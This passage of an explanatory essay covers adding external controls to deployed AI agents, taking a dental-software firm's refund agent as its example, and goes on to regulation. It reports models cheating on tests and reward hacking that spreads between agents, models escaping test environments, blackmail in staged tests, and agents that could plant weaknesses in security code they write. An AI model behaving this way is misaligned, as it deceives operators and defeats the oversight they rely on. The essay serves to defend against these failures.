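| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least, but the developer is only a rough guide, since one Gemini 4 model cheated more than twice as often as another. The scenarios presumably offer more chances to cheat than a billing ticket does, so the rates do not predict how often the operations agent would cheat. The title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, gives the reason for concern: the same tendency could do more damage where more is at stake.

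A newer model is not necessarily a safer replacement. In its hacking exercises, AISI found no clear trend in cheating as models became more capable. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 14.1, 11.4 and 12.6 percent of runs. With about 475 runs per model, chance alone could explain those differences.

This is a good reason to put checks outside the model. A $200 limit in the refund function applies to every model in the table. A model that cheats more will hit the limit more often, and will probably do more harm through steps the rules permit. Rules drafted from logs are less reliable when the model changes, because a new model may use the shell for a job the old one did with the billing tool. The firm should replay old tickets before it switches models, as it would for a rebuilt agent, and compare both the refunds and the number of refusals.

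### Cheats that other agents copy

Ganapathy and colleagues also assumed that the X server's clients could communicate only through the server or the operating system, where a check could intercept the exchange. Agents often read each other's notes and build on each other's work, and can pick up bad habits that way.

Vaid (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six models. The agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When their instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated.

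Rejecting a cheat did little to stop agents from cheating. Most agents copied a cheat labelled as rejected in the record, and 34 percent cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. The behaviour also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70 percent of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen only an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

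When one AI agent's attempt is blocked, other agents can learn from it and try the same thing. Old software doesn't really do this. If SELinux refuses one program's request, a second program does not read the error message and repeat the request. Agents may be less likely to copy a blocked attempt when their instructions don't make success depend on passing a visible test.

An operator can keep records of refused attempts out of anything other agents read. At the dental firm, the record of a blocked refund should go to the engineer's log. If the scaffold wrote it in the ticket's notes, the planned appointments agent might read it.

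### Where agents are easier to control

Researchers needed special tools to interpret the X server's recordings, but an agent's log is mostly text, which a person can read and another model can search. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the company Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (The Next Web) reports a much larger search, which found four models that had reached the open internet because of a misconfiguration.

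The evidence had been in those logs before anyone searched them. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue compiled by model evaluators, contains no case in which an agent took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident in it. The catalogue may give too favourable a picture, since an agent that successfully erased its traces would be less likely to appear in it. CyberScoop reporter Johnson quotes a warning from AISI that future models may be better at hiding their actions.

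A developer can also retrain a model, and the correction then reaches everyone who uses the new version, whereas Google's engineers had to fix their C++ bugs one at a time. Anthropic reports substantial progress on an earlier problem, models resorting to blackmail in staged tests. Cheating may be harder to remove. In Johnson's article, AISI's researchers point out that developers have known about it for more than a year, and that training it away "may not be easy". The dental firm can't retrain somebody else's model, so it can only rewrite its instructions to the model or choose another one.

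Agents also don't resent restrictions as staff may. Some Fedora administrators switched SELinux off, but an agent can request a new permission for every ticket without getting annoyed. The people working with the agent can still lose patience, as did the Claude Code users who turned off its permission checks. The advantage therefore applies much less to prompts that interrupt a person than to restrictions that affect only the agent, such as a credential that expires after two minutes.

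### Treating agents as insiders

Companies already have rules for people who could do serious damage with the access their jobs require. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella (2026), proposes applying the same approach to AI models. He argues, without claiming that models are malicious, that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised, and that controls must allow for both.

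Much of the proposal is established security practice, such as separate identities, limited privileges, logs and containment. The controls must sit outside the model. Nadella traces this principle to the 1970s, when Anderson required a reference monitor to be tamper-proof. Every meaningful action should leave a human-readable record that the model cannot alter, and an authorised person should be able to stop a model mid-task. Nadella also wants models to show their reasoning, but does not consider it dependable enough to serve as the record.

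*Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) compares an agent to a brilliant analyst who still has no signing rights on the company's treasury account. Choosing someone capable and deciding how much authority to give them are separate decisions, but Neely observes that most companies make both with a single click when they install an agent.

Microsoft's *Applying security fundamentals to AI* (March 2026) offers a milder comparison. It recommends treating an AI system like a very new, very junior colleague and deciding when it should stop and check with someone. This advice is useful for designing a task, but it relies on the agent to stop. Anthropic's October cases are a reason to prefer Nadella's version, in which the limits hold even if the agent does not stop.

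The comparison with insiders also has weaknesses. An employee who steals may lose a job or go to prison, and a company can't threaten a model with either. Copies of a model are also much more alike than colleagues are. If two independent reviewers each miss 10 percent of bad refunds, together they miss about 1 percent. If both reviewers are copies of the same model, they may overlook the same refunds and together miss nearly 10 percent. Nadella therefore says that no model should be responsible for verifying its own work. A firm that wants a second model as a reviewer should choose one from a different developer, though the two may still miss some of the same errors.

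### When agents write the security code

The programs that SELinux restrained did not write the Linux kernel. Redwood Research's *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?* is about what happens if the AI systems being restrained write the security-critical infrastructure themselves. Redwood studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their operators. The essay's scenario is an AI company in 2027 with 200,000 copies of a superhuman AI programmer, each working at 30 times human speed.

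In the more hopeful version, the agents use the company's computers as its researchers do now, by submitting jobs to a scheduler, and software the agents did not write limits what those jobs can reach. In the worse version, the agents rewrite the scheduler, the operating system and the network software, and a hostile agent could hide a weakness in any part that is rewritten.

Several pressures make the worse version more likely. New hardware needs new low-level code, and agents may be able to make existing code much faster. A company worried about security flaws in standard software might even have agents replace it in a hurry.

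Isolation could also weaken without any new code. Researchers today often work in separate environments, which wastes some computing power but keeps them from disrupting each other. Agents could instead coordinate closely on one shared machine, which would make it much harder to track what information passes between them. Redwood compares the leaks from shared hardware to sharing a bathroom, where you learn when your housemate showers unless you each have fixed hours, which leave the room empty part of the time.

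On the other hand, strict access control could be more practical with agents than with people, because agents could tolerate very detailed permissions with little difficulty. The essay does not settle which tendency will be stronger. It also warns that the more hopeful outcome would still be dangerous, because an agent whose job is to generate training data could corrupt a future model without violating any permission.

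Few firms will run 200,000 agents, but the dental firm faces a small version of the same choice if it lets an agent rebuild its scaffold. An agent can write most of the new code, but a person should read line by line the part that enforces the refund limit, and no agent should have permission to change that part afterwards.

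## Who makes a retrofit happen, and who pays for it?

The dental-software firm pays its engineer to read the refund code line by line, and its support staff lose time whenever a ticket waits for approval, but much of the benefit goes to other people. If the operations agent leaks clinics' bank details, the clinics suffer most of the harm. If a database supplier starts to accept narrow tokens in place of passwords, all of its customers can restrict their agents. Firms therefore have less reason to add protection than the total harm would justify. Governments have tried to correct this with orders, requests and product rules.

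### Why nobody goes first

Some protections are useful only if others have them too, so the first to adopt one may gain almost nothing, even if it would be worth a lot once most of the network had it. *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) examines how such protections get their first users. By 2006, researchers had designed at least six ways to secure the messages in which internet providers tell each other where to send traffic, but no provider had adopted any of them.

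Suppose that ten software suppliers have agents that send each other requests. They could sign each request to prove which agent sent it and on whose authority. Signing costs a supplier $20,000 a year. It saves $4,000 a year in manual checks for each partner that also signs, so with *k* such partners the supplier's yearly gain is

4,000*k* − 20,000

| Partners that already sign | Yearly gain from signing |
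|---|---|
| 0 | −$20,000 |
| 3 | −$8,000 |
| 5 | $0 |
| 6 | $4,000 |
| 9 | $16,000 |

If all ten suppliers sign, each gains $16,000 a year, but a supplier that signs alone loses $20,000. Each does best by waiting for the others, so none signs first.

A rule that covered only six of the suppliers would be enough to change this. Those six would break even, the seventh would gain $4,000 by joining them, and the rest would gain more. A shared standard that halved the cost of signing would also help, because four suppliers that started together would then each gain $2,000 a year without any rule.

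The firm's own refund limit doesn't have this problem because, like HTTPS on a single site, it works even if no one else has one.

### When the harm falls on somebody else

A firm may still refuse to pay for a check that works on its own. Suppose the agent has a 5 percent chance each year of leaking bank details, and a leak would do $2 million of damage. The expected harm is $100,000 a year. A check that prevents it costs $30,000 a year, including the delays it causes. If the firm bears a share *s* of the harm, the check pays for itself only when

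*s* × 100,000 > 30,000

which means that *s* must be above 0.3. If clinics bear 80 percent of the harm, the firm would spend $30,000 to save itself $20,000. It will probably leave the agent as it is, although the check would prevent $70,000 more harm than it costs.

Making the firm liable for the clinics' losses would raise the share it bears. A customer could do the same by contract. For example, a chain of clinics could refuse to buy from any supplier whose agents can read bank details without a check. An insurer could charge more for an agent that uses an employee's password. Neither the customer nor the insurer would need a new law, but there is little public evidence so far that customers or insurers make such demands.

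For now, most of the pressure is against adding security. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US standards agency NIST, observes that early users of agents are putting features and immediate value ahead of security because managers want to show a return on their spending.

### The federal zero-trust deadline

In January 2022, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) ordered federal agencies to adopt zero trust, the approach behind BeyondCorp, in which being on the office network gives users no special access. Biometric Update's *White House leans harder on agency heads to implement zero trust* reports that the order, memo M-22-09, set a deadline of 30 September 2024.

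The order came without enough money to carry it out. GovWin IQ's *OMB Puts Federal Agencies on the Path to Zero Trust Cybersecurity* (2022) explains that until the fiscal year 2024 budget, agencies had to pay from existing budgets or apply to a government modernisation fund. That fiscal year began in October 2023, so regular funding could arrive only in the last twelve months before the deadline.

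Official completion rates were high. In the month of the deadline, the government's chief information officer, Clare Martorana, said the 24 largest agencies were all "in the high 90 percent range". Across all agencies, completion had risen from 81 to 87 percent. If both figures use the same measure, the smaller agencies were well behind. But MeriTalk's *How to Track Federal Progress on Zero Trust* points out that Martorana did not define the goals precisely. The percentage of tasks completed also doesn't show whether intruders now find it harder to get in.

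Agencies have had similar doubts about OMB's security metrics in general. In an audit by GAO, Congress's audit office, they suggested that OMB change the metrics to better measure how effective their security is. M-22-09 clearly got agencies to do a lot of work, but we can't tell from the published figures how much safer it made them.

### CISA's request for memory-safety plans

The US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI tried a gentler method with software makers. In October 2024, they issued guidance for products that serve critical infrastructure. They called it dangerous for makers of existing products written in languages such as C and C++ not to publish a memory-safety plan by 1 January 2026. After 78 public comments, the agencies revised the guidance in January 2025 and recommended publishing the plan by the end of 2025.

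Under CISA and FBI's *Product Security Bad Practices* (2025), a software maker's memory-safety plan should set out which code the maker will deal with first, such as code that faces the network or handles encryption. The maker should show that the plan will greatly reduce memory-safety flaws, and make a reasonable effort to follow it. The agencies suggest much the same approach as Google's.

However, the guidance is voluntary, and it exempts products whose makers have announced that support will end before 2030. The main reward for following it is a better reputation with customers. Even so, it was controversial, and Livesay (2025) reports in *CISA updates bad practices guide for product security based on stakeholder input* that some in the industry saw it as a possible first step towards making software makers liable for flaws.

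In June 2025, CISA (2025) announced another guide, written with the National Security Agency, on the obstacles to adopting memory-safe languages. But almost a year after the deadline, neither CISA nor the FBI seems to have published a count of the makers that produced a plan. Some surely did, and a few large companies had already started this work for their own reasons. Without a count, nobody can tell whether the request changed what the other makers did.

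### Agents already in service under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its strictest duties apply only to high-risk systems. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* lists biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and border management among the uses that can make a system high-risk. AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products also counts. An agent that refunds duplicate charges would normally not be high-risk, but one that screens job applicants for dental clinics probably would be.

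According to Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published*, a supplier can't avoid the duties by banning high-risk uses in its terms of service if its own marketing promotes them.

Article 14 of the Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, guard against relying on it too readily, overrule its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For an agent, meeting these requirements would take much of what a retrofit adds, including readable logs and a way to interrupt a task.

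These duties were to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law adopted in July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also revised Article 111, which covers systems already on the market.

| High-risk system | Duties apply from | If it was already on the market or in use |
|---|---|---|
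| Listed use, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 | Exempt until its design changes significantly |
| Safety component in a regulated product | 2 August 2028 | Exempt until its design changes significantly |
| Either kind, if intended for public authorities | The same dates | Must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case |

An agent for private customers can therefore stay outside the high-risk duties if it was lawfully on the market or in use before the relevant date and its design has not changed significantly since. The exemption has no end date, though it doesn't cover practices the Act bans. It also extends to copies, so a supplier that sells its recruitment agent to one clinic in November 2027 can keep selling the same design to other private customers for years.

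The EU AI Act doesn't set a precise threshold for a significant change. Its recitals treat the phrase as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification", the test for when a high-risk system needs a new assessment. Under *Recital 128*, that covers a new purpose or a change that may affect whether the system complies, such as a new software architecture. In June 2026, CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported that the EU's AI Office was still drafting guidelines on the subject.

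This gives suppliers a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid major redesigns. Adding a small check to the scaffold might not count as a significant change, but a rebuild that separates reading from acting, as CaMeL does, probably would. A supplier that rebuilt its recruitment agent to make it safer could then face the full set of duties, while a competitor that left an older, weaker agent alone would face none of them. The delay extends this exemption to every eligible system launched in the extra 16 months. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, called the combination "a loophole", according to Agent Liability EU, a website whose account is less reliable than the law itself.

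There is a reasonable argument for some exemption, because without one suppliers would have to reassess every existing system by the same day, and some customers might lose software they depend on. Many agents may also lose the exemption fairly soon, because their suppliers keep changing the models and tools. If the AI Office decides that a new model is a significant change, a supplier could keep the exemption only by staying with an old one. It would help if the guidelines stated that adding a limit, a log or a stop button doesn't end the exemption, so that suppliers aren't discouraged from improving oversight.

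### Standards and investigations in the United States

NIST cannot require the dental firm to give its agent a separate account, but it can make doing so cheaper. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

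NIST has since published some of the pieces. It finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse in September (NIST, 2026) and published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* in October (Booth, 2026). In November, the demonstration was still only planned, and NCCoE was still inviting comments via the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

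The government needs this work for its own agents too. In August, intelligence official Doug Cossa said the government had no unified system across agencies for establishing an AI agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). NIST's August blog post argues that for consumers, the "secure path" also has to be the "easy path", or people will keep lending agents their passwords.

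The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can compel companies to answer questions. It began an inquiry into AI companies in the summer of 2026. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that news of the inquiry came a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House. In October, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026). Later that month, it also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

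An inquiry like this can make a company bear more of the harm even before any penalty, because the company has to pay lawyers and explain its past decisions. But the inquiry is directed at the firms that make the models, while the dental firm decides which password its agent uses. The FTC had announced no findings by the end of October, so it is too early to tell whether the inquiry will change how companies restrict their agents.

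### Results or paperwork

The case for mandates is strongest when outsiders bear most of the harm. If the dental firm bears only a fifth of the damage from a leak, better advice won't make the check profitable. A rule would also bind its competitors, so the firm wouldn't lose customers to a rival whose agent works faster without the check. And a deadline gives managers a reason to pay for work they would otherwise put off.

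The case against government requirements is that officials can count documents more easily than prevented break-ins. CISA and the FBI asked for plans, and OMB reported how much of its programme the agencies had completed. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Compliance* (2025) examined whether the US Defense Department had met a 2022 law's requirements to develop a zero-trust strategy and principles. A department could meet such requirements before changing much on its network. Paperwork is also a greater burden for small firms, which is partly why the Digital Omnibus extends some of the AI Act's relief to more companies.

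A requirement for human oversight is especially easy to meet on paper. A firm could appoint a trained reviewer, give that person a stop button and record every approval, but the reviewer might still approve nearly everything. In Anthropic's experiment, most of the testers let a clearly dangerous command through.

Regulators could avoid some of this by asking for test results. The dental firm's $201 refund is already a suitable test. An inspector could ask to see the scaffold refuse it, then try the same refund through the shell. This would take a few minutes and reveal more than a written policy, though only about the routes the inspector thought to try.
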